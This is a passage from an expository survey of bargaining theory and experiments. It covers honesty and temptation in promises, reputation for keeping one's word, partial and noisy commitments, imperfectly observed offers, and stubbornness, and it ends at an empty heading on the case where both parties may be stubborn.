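When Boles and colleagues revealed a proposer's lie, responders were more likely to reject that proposer's offers than similar offers from someone who had told the truth or whose lies had stayed hidden. This punishment hardly changed the exposed proposers' behaviour. It also left both sides with less money, because a responder who rejects a decent offer from a known liar gives up their own share too.

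Bargainers also limit their demands for reasons other than doubts about credibility. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) let responders bind themselves in advance to reject low proposals. These responders were then in the same position as the proposer in an ordinary ultimatum game, but they demanded less than such proposers do and less than theory predicts.

### Promises that are tempting to break

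A speaker may be tempted to break a promise after the other party has done its share, because the speaker could then take the benefit and give nothing back. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016) argued in *Honesty and Informal Agreements* that an honest person's promise may not be as good as a contract, even if the person would never break it. Breaking a contract brings a penalty, so there is little temptation to do so. Someone who has given only their word has to resist a profitable chance to cheat, which is unpleasant. In their model, this discomfort rises with the amount the person could gain by cheating. Honest people always endure it and keep their word, but they take it into account before they agree to anything.

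A simple game was used to test the model. Player A can either end the game or let player B divide $30 between them. If A ends it, A gets $10 and B gets nothing in one version, and each gets $5 in the other, so B's disagreement point is either zero or $5. A player B who cared only about money would keep the whole $30, and a player A who expected this would end the game. Both can do better if B promises to share and A believes the promise.

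To see how temptation could change the deal, suppose that resisting it costs B the equivalent of 80 cents for every dollar he could gain by cheating. If they agree to split the $30 equally, he could gain another $15 by cheating, so keeping his word costs him $12 and leaves him a net benefit of $3. He would accept that split if his disagreement point were zero, but if it were $5, he would agree only if he could keep a little over $16. With a binding contract he would accept $15 in either case.

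Dufwenberg and colleagues compared four versions of their model. The versions differed in whether the parties split all the money equally or only their gains over the disagreement point, and in whether they counted temptation costs when working out an equal split. Arizona students then sent each other as many proposals as they liked before playing the game once for real money. Some pairs made binding agreements and others made informal ones.

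All 51 pairs in the informal sessions reached an agreement, and in 50 of them A agreed to let B divide the money. All but one of those A players kept their word. Of the 49 B players who then divided the money, 33 took exactly the agreed amount and two took less. The other 14 took more, including five who took the whole $30. Complete honesty is therefore a fair approximation for most of these subjects, although cheating would usually have earned them $15.

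Talking helped create trust. In later sessions without negotiation, when B's disagreement point was zero, 9 of 26 A players ended the game, compared with 1 of 24 who had made an informal agreement. B players also had reasons to share other than keeping a promise. Of the 17 whom A trusted without an agreement, nine split the money equally.

The agreements best fitted a version of the model in which the parties split all the money equally unless temptation would make an equal split unacceptable to one of them, in which case that party receives more. Dufwenberg and colleagues called this a "square deal". When B's disagreement point was zero, 21 of the 24 informal agreements were equal splits and none gave B more than half. When it was $5, equal splits made up 18 of the 26 informal agreements, and the other eight gave B more than half. Temptation costs would produce this pattern, but B's stronger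 position without a deal may explain some of the difference, because 4 of 25 binding contracts also gave B more than half when the disagreement point was $5.

### Building a reputation for honesty

Subjects who play once have only their conscience to hold them to a promise, but people who deal repeatedly also have a reputation to lose. In the early 1990s, the investment bank First Boston lost many of its key staff to Merrill Lynch after Archibald Cox Jr failed to pay the high bonuses he had promised. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, used this example to show how damaging a broken promise can be, and asked what a reputation for keeping promises is worth.

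In the main example, a firm serves a long series of customers, each of whom visits once. Each day the firm learns whether high quality is cheap or expensive to produce, then announces the quality it will supply. Customers hear the announcement and know whether the firm has kept its word in the past, but they never learn its costs. An honest firm chooses what to announce and always keeps its word, while an opportunistic firm breaks its word when doing so is profitable. The honest firm can therefore vary its quality from day to day, unlike a stubborn type, which would do the same thing every day.

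The firm earns 1 by supplying high quality to a trusting customer on a cheap day and loses 1 by doing so on an expensive day. Supplying low quality to a trusting customer earns it 2, but customers who expect low quality stay away, and the firm earns nothing. Suppose three-quarters of days are cheap. A firm that supplied high quality every day to maintain its reputation would average 0.5. If customers believed its announcements, it could supply high quality on cheap days and admit to low quality on expensive ones, for an average of 0.75. A Stackelberg leader that could commit each day to a single best action would earn the same.

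Honesty alone does not guarantee this payoff. Suppose customers believe that any firm announcing high quality is opportunistic and will supply low quality. They won't buy whatever a firm announces, so both honest and opportunistic firms announce low quality and earn nothing. An honest firm could announce and supply high quality, but it would lose money that day without improving its reputation. Later customers would see only that it had kept its word, as it would have if it had announced and supplied low quality. No firm therefore has a reason to prove the customers wrong, so they remain suspicious.

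A little uncertainty about what the firm can do can remove this trap. Suppose on rare days it can supply only high quality, perhaps because inspectors are visiting, and on other rare days only low quality, perhaps because a key worker is ill. An honest firm must then announce high quality at least occasionally, so customers cannot take the announcement as proof of dishonesty. If they still distrust the announcement, they must see a substantial chance that the firm will break its word, so when the firm keeps its word, they have to raise their estimate that it is honest. This can happen only a limited number of times before they start to believe the announcements.

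Fudenberg and colleagues proved that, when such restrictions are rare and the firm is patient enough, both honest and opportunistic firms earn close to the ideal average or more in every equilibrium. In the example, if each restriction applies on 1% of days, a very patient firm can count on earning at least 0.725.

The firm may need considerable patience. The proof gives an upper limit on the expected number of days on which customers would distrust some announcement. If customers initially think there is a 1% chance that the firm is honest, the limit is 919 days when each restriction applies 1% of the time and 90 days when each applies 10% of the time. Customers might learn faster, but the proof does not guarantee it. Rarer restrictions bring the firm's eventual earnings closer to the ideal but weaken the guarantee about how soon it reaches them.

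The result also extends to an honest firm that sometimes has to break its word because it makes its announcement before it knows what it can supply. In this case, the result holds only if the firm rarely breaks its word and makes every possible announcement at least occasionally, if only by mistake.

All of this assumes that customers think the firm might be honest by nature. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, studied sellers who would all gain by cheating a buyer who trusted them, and who differ only in how much high quality costs them. A seller can still profit from buyers' uncertainty about her cost. Suppose she earns 1 from a trusting buyer by supplying low quality and 0.4 by supplying high quality, and buyers gain as much from high quality as they lose from low. She could average at most 0.4 if buyers knew her cost, but up to about 0.62 if they thought she might be a seller who earns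 0.8 from high quality.

In the equilibria Pei constructed to reach such payoffs, the seller delivers high quality often enough to keep buyers interested, cheats some of them, and then rebuilds her reputation. Buyers continue to trust her because they think she may be a low-cost seller, who cheats less often. But 0.62 is the most she could earn, and in other equilibria no buyer ever trusts her and she earns nothing.

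## Commitments that can fail or be withdrawn

A bargainer may give way on a demand that she fully meant to hold, because whatever was supposed to tie her hands was weaker than she expected. A partial commitment is one that may not take hold, or that the party who made it can revoke at a price. The house buyer's bet against paying more than $16,000 would be partial if courts enforced such bets only nine times in ten, or if he could pay the third party $1,000 to cancel it. (A commitment may also hold but go unseen, which is a different problem.)

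Abhinay Muthoo's textbook chapter *Commitment Tactics* (1999) takes two examples of partial commitment from Schelling: union officials who risk their posts by settling for too little, and a government that makes public statements before international talks so that voters will resent any concession. A minister who has promised to get 70 can still accept 50, but she will lose votes. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost. She may not know how large it is until she has made her demand and seen how the public reacts.

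### Learning the cost of backing down too late

Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) built the first formal model of Schelling's argument around this uncertainty. Two parties state their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, they have a deal. If not, each party privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. Both then decide, again at the same time, whether to stick to their demand or accept what the other has left for them. If both stick, they get nothing.

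Crawford worked mainly with costs of backing down that are either zero or too high for backing down to be worthwhile. A party that draws the high cost never backs down, so its commitment succeeds. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, simplified the model by assuming that if both parties back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of what remains. Suppose each party independently draws the high cost with probability s.

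Suppose the surplus is 100 and s is 0.2. An even split is not an equilibrium, because either party could do better by asking for 60 while the other asks for 50. There is a 4% chance that both draw the high cost, in which case the greedier party gets nothing. There is a 16% chance that only the greedier party is locked in, and it gets 60. There is another 16% chance that only its rival is locked in, and the greedier party accepts the remaining 50. In the other 64% of cases both back down, and the greedier party gets 55. Its average is 52.8, compared with 50 from an even split.

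The rival can reason the same way. In one equilibrium both demand 60, and they fail to agree 4% of the time. Each averages 48, less than an even split would give them. Neither demands more than 60, because that would leave its rival so little that the rival would stick to its own demand even if backing down carried no penalty.

In an earlier draft, Dutta worked out the general case, in which each party demands 50 + 50s and the negotiation fails with probability s². This equilibrium exists for every s between zero and one. If s is below one-half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure. Two rational parties who know the odds exactly can still fail to agree, because each accepts the risk of deadlock for the chance that only its own commitment will hold.

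With stronger commitments, such as s = 0.9, the even split is an equilibrium again, because a party that asked for more would probably leave both sides locked into incompatible demands. But in another equilibrium, both sides demand 95 and get nothing 81% of the time.

### When each attempt may fail

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker conclusion in 2008. In their model, each party either waits or pays a small cost to try to commit to a demand of its choice. A party that waits, or whose attempt fails, stays flexible and accepts whatever a committed opponent leaves. Two flexible parties compromise, and two parties committed to incompatible demands get nothing. Suppose the surplus is 100, an attempt costs 1 and a compromise gives each party 50.

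Ellingsen and Miettinen looked for outcomes that survive iterated strict dominance. A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy, or a random mix of others, does better whatever the opponent does. A rational party never uses such a strategy, so its opponent can ignore it, and further strategies may then become dominated.

If commitments never fail, the elimination proceeds as follows:

1. Committing to 50 or less is worse than waiting. A flexible opponent would agree to 50 anyway, and a waiting party gets everything that a committed opponent leaves, without paying the cost of 1.
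2. Every remaining commitment is for more than half, so any two commitments clash. A party that commits now gains only if its opponent is waiting, and a waiting opponent accepts anything. It may as well demand all 100. (Strictly, each demand between 50 and 100 does worse than demanding 100 most of the time and occasionally waiting.)
3. Each party is left with two strategies, which are to wait or to demand everything.

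This leaves three equilibrium outcomes. In two, one party demands 100 and gets the whole surplus while the other waits. Which party does so may depend on expectations, or the parties may race to commit first. In the third, each party randomises and demands 100 with a probability of 98%. Both therefore demand 100 about 96% of the time, and each gains only 1 on average.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with a probability s below 1. Waiting was the best reply to a rival who was certain to be committed, because a clash would bring nothing. If the rival's attempt might fail, however, a party that makes its own attempt has a chance of taking all 100. With s at 0.9, a party that waits gets 50 if its rival's attempt fails, for an average of 5. A party that also attempts to demand 100 has a 9% chance of getting it and a 1% chance that both attempts fail and they split the surplus. Its average is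 9.5, or 8.5 after the cost of the attempt. Attempting is also better if the rival waits, so both parties attempt whatever they expect the other to do. The only remaining outcome is that both try to demand everything, and they reach no deal with probability s².

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (s) | Chance of no deal (s²) | Average from attempting, if the rival attempts | Average from waiting, if the rival attempts |
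|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 47 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 36.5 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 8.5 | 5 |

Both would get 50 if neither made an attempt. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party gains by taking an action whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither takes it than if both do.

The advantage of attempting over waiting in this example is 50 × s × (1 − s), minus the cost of the attempt. At s = 0.99 the advantage before subtracting the cost is only about 0.5, so the argument would fail with a cost of 1. Commitments that are almost certain to succeed therefore make conflict unavoidable only if the cost of attempting them is very small. In that case, a slight doubt about success leads to the loss of most of the surplus, because neither party is content to be the one who waits. If commitments never failed, the parties might settle on a one-sided outcome that wasted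 only the cost of one attempt.

### Why it helps to face a high price for backing down

In these models the parties either don't know the cost of backing down in advance or have no choice about whether to back down. In Muthoo's 1996 model, both parties know the costs from the start, and the cost rises with the amount conceded. As Dutta (2012) describes it in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, both parties state a demand. If the demands are incompatible, the Nash bargaining solution determines the deal, taking into account each party's cost of accepting less than it demanded. In equilibrium the demands are compatible, the outcome is efficient, and a party's share rises with its marginal cost of conceding.

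When the cost of backing down is proportional to the concession, the party with the higher cost per unit gets the larger share. Suppose that each unit conceded costs party 1 k₁ and party 2 k₂. Once their demands clash, an extra unit of the surplus is worth 1 + k₁ to party 1, because it receives the unit and avoids the cost of conceding it. The same unit is worth 1 + k₂ to party 2. The Nash solution favours the party to which the unit is worth more, and party 1's equilibrium share is (1 + k₁)/(2 + k₁ + k₂). If k₁ is 1 and k₂ is zero, party 1 gets two-thirds. If k₁ and k₂ are equal, the parties split the surplus equally, whether the costs are zero or high.

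Dutta replaced the Nash solution with the choice in Crawford's model, so when demands clash, each party either sticks to its own demand or accepts the other's offer. Suppose k₁ is 3, k₂ is 1 and the parties are about to split 100 equally. Party 1 could ask for 70 instead. If it then backed down, it would receive 50 but lose 60 for conceding 20 units (3 for each), so it would prefer no deal. Party 2 can see this and gives in, because it would receive 30 and lose only 20, which is better than nothing.

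Party 1 cannot raise its demand too far. If it asked for 90, party 2 would receive 10 by backing down but lose 40 for doing so. Party 2 would then also prefer no deal to backing down, and both would keep their commitments. An excessive demand therefore strengthens the opponent's commitment, and a bargainer has to weigh a larger share against this effect. The effect is absent if commitments succeed or fail with fixed odds.

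In this example party 1 gets between 60 and 80 in equilibrium. If it got less than 60, it could gain by raising its demand, and if it got more than 80, party 2 could gain by raising its own. If both costs were ten times as high, party 1 would get between about 73 and 76. As the costs rise further, the range narrows toward 75, where the parties divide the surplus in proportion to their costs. In Muthoo's model party 1 gets about 67 with the original costs, so in both models the party with the higher cost of conceding gets more.

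### Negotiations that can start again

Parties who reach an impasse can often try again later. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) extended the model to negotiations with no fixed end. If both parties stick to incompatible demands, they make new demands in the next round, but a later deal is worth less to them. A party deciding whether to back down therefore compares the offer with what it expects from the next round, instead of with getting nothing.

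In every equilibrium where the parties do not randomise their demands, they eventually divide the whole surplus, though this may take several rounds of deadlock. Dutta argued that bargainers who know each other well would not go through with a plan if both preferred another available one. Such bargainers agree immediately, and as the penalties for backing down grow very large, the only division that remains possible for them is the Kalai bargaining solution.

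The Kalai solution, named after the economist Ehud Kalai, divides the gains between the parties in a fixed ratio. In Dutta's model, the ratio depends on each party's cost of conceding and its patience. When this cost is proportional to the amount conceded, each party's share is proportional to its cost of conceding a unit divided by the fraction of a deal's value it loses by waiting one round. Suppose conceding a unit costs party 1 three times as much as party 2. If both are equally patient and they are dividing 100, party 1 gets 75 and party 2 gets 25. If party 1 loses 10% of the value by waiting a round and party 2 loses 5%, party 1 gets 60 and party 2 gets 40.

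Bargainers without this mutual understanding may take longer to agree. Dutta found equilibria in which they open with extreme demands and soften them over time, as happens in many real negotiations. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) modeled another source of delay, commitments that last for a while and then lapse at random. The parties start with incompatible commitments and hold out until one lapses. The quicker commitments lapse, the more equal the eventual terms. A failed commitment ends the deadlock in this model, whereas in the 2008 model the chance of failure led both sides into deadlock.

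### Which assumptions lead to conflict

One important difference between the models is whether a party's demand affects the other's willingness to give in. In the 2008 model it doesn't. An attempt to commit succeeds with the same probability whether the demand is for 60 or 100, so nothing discourages the parties from demanding everything. Dutta objected that many things could make a bargainer stick to a demand, but it is hard to see what would force one to back down regardless of what the other side does. If both find that they can back down without penalty and one is about to, the other has good reason to stick to its demand. The objection applies well to a politician's pledge, but less well if a failed attempt returns a party to ordinary negotiation, where accepting what the other side leaves is better than a deadlock.

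The models also differ in whether modest commitments are worth making. In Crawford's model, the even split at s = 0.9 is stable because each party has announced a demand for 50 and will probably be unable to retreat from it, which protects that party against a greedier rival. In the 2008 model, a commitment to 50 costs something and never does better than waiting, so neither party makes one. Both are then exposed to an opponent who demands everything.

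The range of possible costs can also change the result. In Dutta's 2011 paper, both parties learn both costs after stating their demands. One of his examples is the dispute between the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government over the contents of an anti-corruption bill. When they took their positions, nobody knew which side the public would favour. Polls and rallies soon showed unprecedented support for Hazare. He could not have retreated without losing credibility with his supporters, and the government eventually backed down.

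If the cost of backing down can only be zero or prohibitive, disagreement remains possible even when both parties are certain to face the same cost. But Dutta showed that disagreement disappears if the shared cost can also take any value in between and the parties observe it with a very small error. When demands clash, the party with the smaller demand leaves more for its rival to accept, so the greedier party backs down unless the cost is so high that neither does. Each party would rather make the smaller demand, so no pair of incompatible demands is stable. If the parties draw separate costs, disagreement also disappears when high costs are likely enough.

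According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, by Miettinen and Andrés Perea, the 2008 argument implies that clashing attempts at commitment are unavoidable if the parties can commit only before negotiations begin and those commitments might fail. Having more parties can also make agreement harder. In *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2024) studied groups whose members can declare a minimum share before each round, which may or may not bind them. They showed that requiring everyone's consent can lead to wasteful delay because each member can block the deal, whereas a majority could leave out a member who asked for too much.

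### How people use commitments in experiments

In the experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen, commitments always held. In each of 16 rounds, 288 students in Jena, Germany, were paired with new partners, and each pair had €12 to divide. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer received €2 and the responder nothing. One group played an ordinary ultimatum game. In another group only responders could commit, and in a third both sides could commit at the same time.

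Responders committed to about €6.40 on average, less than the €10 that theory predicts. Proposers committed too, although theory suggests they should have waited to see the responder's commitment and then matched it. By the final rounds, almost everyone on both sides was committing to €5 or €6. Deals were then 26 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary ultimatum game, compared with 21 points more likely when only responders could commit.

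These subjects therefore settled on the even split, which iterated dominance removes from the 2008 model. Committing was free in the experiment, so subjects lost nothing by committing to a modest demand, and they may have cared about fairness as well as money. Chlaß and Miettinen thought people were responding to how much choice their partner had left them. Since no commitment could fail, the experiment cannot show whether a small chance of failure would have brought back the extreme demands.

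Chen, Wang and Zong (2023), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, let responders in an ultimatum game choose how strongly to commit. Each responder named a minimum offer and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Fewer than 40% chose a penalty large enough to make their refusal fully credible, even though proposers offered more to those who did. The rest made partial commitments, like the responder who demanded 80 but would forfeit only 30 by accepting less.

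Responders might have chosen weak penalties to leave room for a deal in case the proposer was also holding out. To check this, Chen and colleagues told some responders the smallest share their proposer would accept. Chlaß and Miettinen report that this information did not change how responders committed themselves, so that explanation is unlikely. Responders who disliked unequal outcomes were more likely to make partial commitments, as were women.

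## Commitments and offers seen imperfectly

The other side may fail to recognise a commitment even when it is certain to hold. An employer may hear of a union's strike vote only as a rumour, and a government studying satellite photographs may be unable to tell whether its neighbour has built a civilian or a military harbour. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first.

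### A leader whose move may be misreported

In Bagwell's example, a leader chooses a tough action or a moderate one, and a follower then yields or stands firm. The leader could be a firm deciding whether to flood a market, and the follower a rival deciding whether to cut its output. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) lists the payoffs, with the leader's first in each pair.

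| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is tough | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader is moderate | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader gets 1 more by being moderate than by being tough. If they chose at the same time, she would therefore be moderate, he would stand firm, and each would get 4. If she moves first and he sees her move, she does better to be tough. He then yields, because that gets him 2 rather than 1, and she gets 5. Being the Stackelberg leader raises her payoff by 1 and lowers his by 2.

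Now suppose he sees only a report of her move, and the report is wrong 10% of the time. There is then only one pure equilibrium (one in which neither party randomises), and in it her first move gains her nothing. He is sure that she is moderate, so he treats a report of toughness as an error and stands firm. Being tough would bring her only 3, so she is moderate, as he expected, and each gets 4. She cannot be tough in a pure equilibrium, because he would be sure of it and yield even after a report of moderation, and she could then get 6 by being moderate.

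This argument holds for any error rate above zero, whether one report in ten is wrong or one in a million, because a follower who is already certain of the leader's move learns nothing from a report that could be wrong.

### An equilibrium close to the leader's ideal

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's claim depends on leaving out mixed (randomized) strategies. The game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader's ideal when the noise is small.

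With a 10% error rate, the leader in this equilibrium is tough 90% of the time. A report of moderation is then equally likely to be wrong, because she was tough (90% × 10%), or right, because she was moderate (10% × 90%). After that report, the follower averages 2.5 whether he yields or stands firm, so he is willing to randomise. After a report of toughness, he is about 99% sure it is true, and he yields.

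He must also yield with probabilities that make her willing to randomise. Being tough lowers her payoff by 1 whatever he does, and his yielding raises it by 2, so toughness must raise the chance that he yields by 0.5. If he yields to a report of moderation with probability y, toughness raises that chance by 0.8 × (1 − y), which equals 0.5 when y is 0.375. She then averages 4.875 from either action, compared with 5 under perfect observation and 4 in the pure equilibrium.

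More generally, with an error rate of e, she averages 5 − e/(1 − 2e), which is about 4.99 when one report in a hundred is wrong. For reports that are right more often than not, Turocy found that this equilibrium exists only if they are right at least 75% of the time. If they are less accurate, even a follower who acts on every report does not respond to toughness often enough to make it worthwhile. In a third equilibrium, the leader is tough only 10% of the time and averages 4.125.

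*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the analysis to several leaders and followers. Unless the payoffs contain unusual coincidences, the game with a little noise has an equilibrium outcome close to at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise.

### Which equilibrium to expect

In the pure equilibrium, each party would lose by changing its own strategy. In the mixed equilibrium, the leader is indifferent between her two actions, and so is the follower after a report of moderation, so neither has a positive reason to keep to the exact odds. Yet in van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players choose between equilibria, perfectly rational players choose the mixed one.

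Players who learn by experience may reach a different equilibrium. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) compared several models of learning and evolution in a similar game. If everyone continually moves towards the best response to the whole population's current play, only the equilibrium close to the leader's ideal survives. If people shift more gradually towards strategies that pay well, populations that start near the pure equilibrium move to it, however small the noise. Occasional random experiments also favour the pure equilibrium in the long run, provided the population is larger than one divided by the error rate. Oechssler and Schlag thought the first model assumed unrealistically well-informed players.

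However, the argument for the pure equilibrium holds only if the follower is surer of the leader's move than of the report. Oechssler and Schlag mention a 1996 paper by B. Adolph, which showed that commitment regains its value if players also make mistakes in carrying out their own choices. Suppose, for example, that the leader does the opposite of what she intends 15% of the time, and reports are still wrong 10% of the time. Even if she always intends to be tough, a report of moderation is more likely to result from a slip than from an error in the report. The same is true of a report of toughness if she always intends to be moderate. The follower therefore does best to act on every report, so the leader does best to aim for toughness.

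A small cost of observing the leader's action can have the same effect as noise. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower has to pay this cost, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if he could not observe the action at all. A follower who is certain what the leader will do won't pay to check. Commitment again regains its value if the players are only boundedly rational, for example if they usually choose the better option but sometimes a worse one. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that a mixed equilibrium fully preserves the value of commitment in a contest where the second mover can pay for a more precise signal. Bagwell's result is therefore a poor guide to cases where the follower has real doubts about what the leader will do.

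### Testing the claim with students

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim on students in Berlin. Payoffs ranged from 0.80 to 6.40 German marks a round and led to the same equilibrium probabilities as Bagwell's. Three groups of 40 students, half of them leaders, played five rounds with a new partner each time. Followers saw the leader's choice without error in one group, and with error rates of 1% and 10% in the other two. In the two groups with errors, the leader put her choice inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip, which determined whether the report on the outside was true. The follower had to choose before opening the envelope. Another 22 students later played ten rounds with a 10% error rate.

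| Error rate | Tough leaders, first round | Tough leaders, last round | Leader tough and follower yields, all rounds | Leader moderate and follower stands firm, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% | 22% |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% | 13% |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% | 40% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% | 24% |

When the error rate was 10%, most leaders began cautiously, as Bagwell's result would suggest, but most became tough with experience. This made sense because followers who received a report of toughness stood firm in only 16 of 212 cases, although the pure equilibrium predicts that they always would. Huck and Müller concluded that followers mostly treat the report as true, and that leaders learn this.

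Followers also had little to gain by always yielding instead of acting on the reports. If every leader was tough, a follower who acted on every report lost an average of 16 pfennigs a round compared with always yielding when the error rate was 10%, and less than 2 pfennigs when it was 1%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the pure equilibrium than for the mixed one. By the last round, the leaders' choices were consistent with the mixed equilibrium, but too few followers received reports of moderation to show whether they yielded with the predicted probability.

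Another possible explanation is that people defer to whoever moves first, even if they learn nothing about the move. Müller's follow-up in *The quality of the signal matters* suggests that the cause is the quality of the signal rather than knowledge of who moved first.

### Offers that the responder sees imperfectly

An offer in a bargaining model is usually a number that both sides can see. In practice, it may be an action, such as a country building installations on disputed islands or a factory choosing how much to pollute, and a rival or regulator must decide whether to tolerate it. Wolitzky (2023), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, models this as an ultimatum game in which the responder observes the offer with some error.

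A claimant takes some amount from a surplus of 100, and a responder sees that amount plus a random error before he accepts or refuses. The two most important assumptions are that he could observe any value, whatever she has taken, and that she can take more than 100, in which case accepting would leave him worse off than having no deal.

The responder cannot accept every time, because the claimant would then take as much as she could and he would do better to refuse. Suppose he correctly expects her to take 90. He gains 10 by accepting, so he dismisses an observation of 130 as an error, just as Bagwell's follower dismisses a surprising report. But then he would accept every time, and she would take more than 90. If he expects her to take more than 100, he always refuses. They can therefore reach agreement only if she takes exactly 100. He gets nothing either way, so he loses nothing by refusing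 when the claim looks too large, and the risk of refusal stops her from taking more.

The signal still affects the responder's choice even if neither player randomises, because a responder who faces a claim for the whole surplus has two best replies, to accept or to reject, whereas Bagwell assumed that the follower has only one best reply to each action.

In the equilibrium with the most agreement, the responder accepts if the observed claim is below a cutoff. At this cutoff, the claimant's gain from claiming slightly more equals her loss from the added risk of refusal. The following figures come from solving Wolitzky's equation for normally distributed errors.

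| Standard deviation of the error | Responder accepts claims that look no larger than | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 117 | 95% |
| 50 | 126 | 70% |
| 100 | 70 | 38% |

(Wolitzky's text gives the 70% figure for a variance of 0.5 with a surplus of 1. His equation gives about 56% there, and 70% for a standard deviation of 0.5.)

When the noise in the responder's observation has a standard deviation of 10, taking 101 instead of 100 gains the claimant 1 unit in about 95% of cases. It also lowers the chance of agreement by about 0.95 percentage points, so on average she loses as much as she gains. Noisier observation makes the responder's reaction less sensitive to what she actually takes, so he has to refuse more often to hold her to 100. The claimant bears the whole loss, because the responder gets zero on average however clearly he sees.

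Both would be at least as well off if she could take slightly less and prove it. Just telling him doesn't help, since she would choose whichever message made him most lenient. A visible payment can help if it is large enough. For example, if she can secretly take at most 130, she could take 130 and openly pay back 30, and he would be willing to accept whatever he saw.

Unlike Fearon's explanation of war, this one does not depend on private information, because each side knows exactly what the other wants. More uncertainty about the least a responder would accept can help or hurt a proposer, but more noise in observing a claim always hurts the claimant.

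The model has other equilibria, including one in which the claimant always takes too much and the responder always refuses. Wolitzky concentrates on the one with the most agreement, partly because it approaches the ordinary ultimatum result as the noise disappears. It is also the only equilibrium that remains if the responder cares even slightly about the signal itself, as a regulator might care about the first month's pollution. But he notes that other small changes select different equilibria. He leaves to future empirical work whether noisier observation leads to more conflict in practice.

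### When the claimant also sees the signal

Responders might hope to do better if the game is repeated. Suppose the claimant takes 60 in each round and the responder is supposed to refuse if the claim looks larger than some limit. He loses 40 by refusing, so he is tempted to accept even when the claim looks too large.

If both sides see the signal, the claimant will notice if the other party fails to enforce the limit. They can then treat the breach as the end of the arrangement, after which she claims everything and he refuses every claim. He enforces the limit to avoid this outcome. The claimant keeps to 60 because a refusal may also lead to permanent conflict. Wolitzky compares the limit to the trip wires that Schelling thought essential to deterrence. If the parties are patient enough, and a very high signal is strong enough evidence of a large claim, this kind of arrangement can support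 almost any division with little conflict.

If only the responder sees the signal, the claimant cannot tell whether he has let a breach pass. If she took 60, he would therefore accept whatever signal he saw, so she would take more. Wolitzky shows that she takes the full 100 in any round in which he might accept, provided that both players' strategies depend only on what both have seen, except that he also uses his latest signal. Patience can still make refusals rare, but the benefit goes to the claimant. More complicated strategies based on private memories might give the responder something, though Wolitzky doubts that they are realistic.

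A party that wants to deter large claims may therefore benefit from committing to publish what it observes. Wolitzky gives the example of firms and governments that hide that hackers have attacked them, which spares them a difficult decision about how to respond but makes future attacks harder to deter.

The outlook is worse if a refusal starts a conflict that nobody can end, because the probability that conflict has broken out then approaches 1 over time, whether or not both sides see the signal. If the risk of refusal ever became negligible, the claimant could take as much as possible from then on.

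### Taking turns to make offers

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining, two parties take turns making offers until one accepts, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less. Wolitzky added noise to how each party sees the other's demands, and studied equilibria in which each party always repeats its own demand and uses the same cutoff for accepting offers. In both the best and the worst of these equilibria for a given party, that party does better when its opponent sees its demands more clearly and when it sees its opponent's demands less clearly.

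A simpler case, in which offers go missing at fixed rates, shows why. Suppose a deal loses 10% of its value each round. If every offer arrives, each party asks for about 53 out of 100 on its turn. If half of party 2's offers go missing and all of party 1's arrive, party 1 can ask for about 76, while party 2 asks for about 31. Party 2 accepts poor terms because a counteroffer may not get through. In the full model, noise leads the responder to refuse some offers, which has much the same effect as losing them. Wolitzky suggests that a firm with skilled lawyers and a busy chief executive may benefit in two ways, since its own contracts are clear and its partners know that it will not study their counteroffers closely.

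Allowing counteroffers can also make each offer more likely to fail. With a standard deviation of 100 on both sides and the same 10% loss from delay, the responder accepts fewer than 10% of offers, compared with 38% in the one-shot game. A claimant who can expect a share from later rounds loses less from a refusal, so the responder has to refuse more often to stop her from asking for too much.

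## Reputation for stubbornness

In Rubinstein's model, each party knows that the other will accept any offer that is better than waiting. Suppose instead that one of them has a small probability z of being a stubborn type, which always makes the same demand and accepts nothing less. Otherwise it is flexible and does whatever gives it the best outcome. A flexible bargainer can then make the stubborn type's demand and hope that its opponent cannot tell the difference. Unlike a one-shot bluff, this pretence becomes more convincing the longer it lasts.

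Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, start from a case in Myerson's 1991 textbook in which only one party might be stubborn. If the parties can make offers frequently, the other, flexible party gives in almost immediately, however small the chance that its opponent is stubborn. Wolitzky sketches the reason. If the demand never changes, the flexible party must eventually conclude that it never will and give in by some date. Shortly before that date, it has little to gain by holding out, because an opponent who is about to get its whole demand has no reason to lower it. The flexible party therefore gives in a little earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier date, back to the start. The argument resembles one that Ronald Coase made in 1972 about a monopolist who cannot commit to a price. Buyers expect price cuts and wait for them, so the monopolist has to start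 low.

### When both parties might be stubborn

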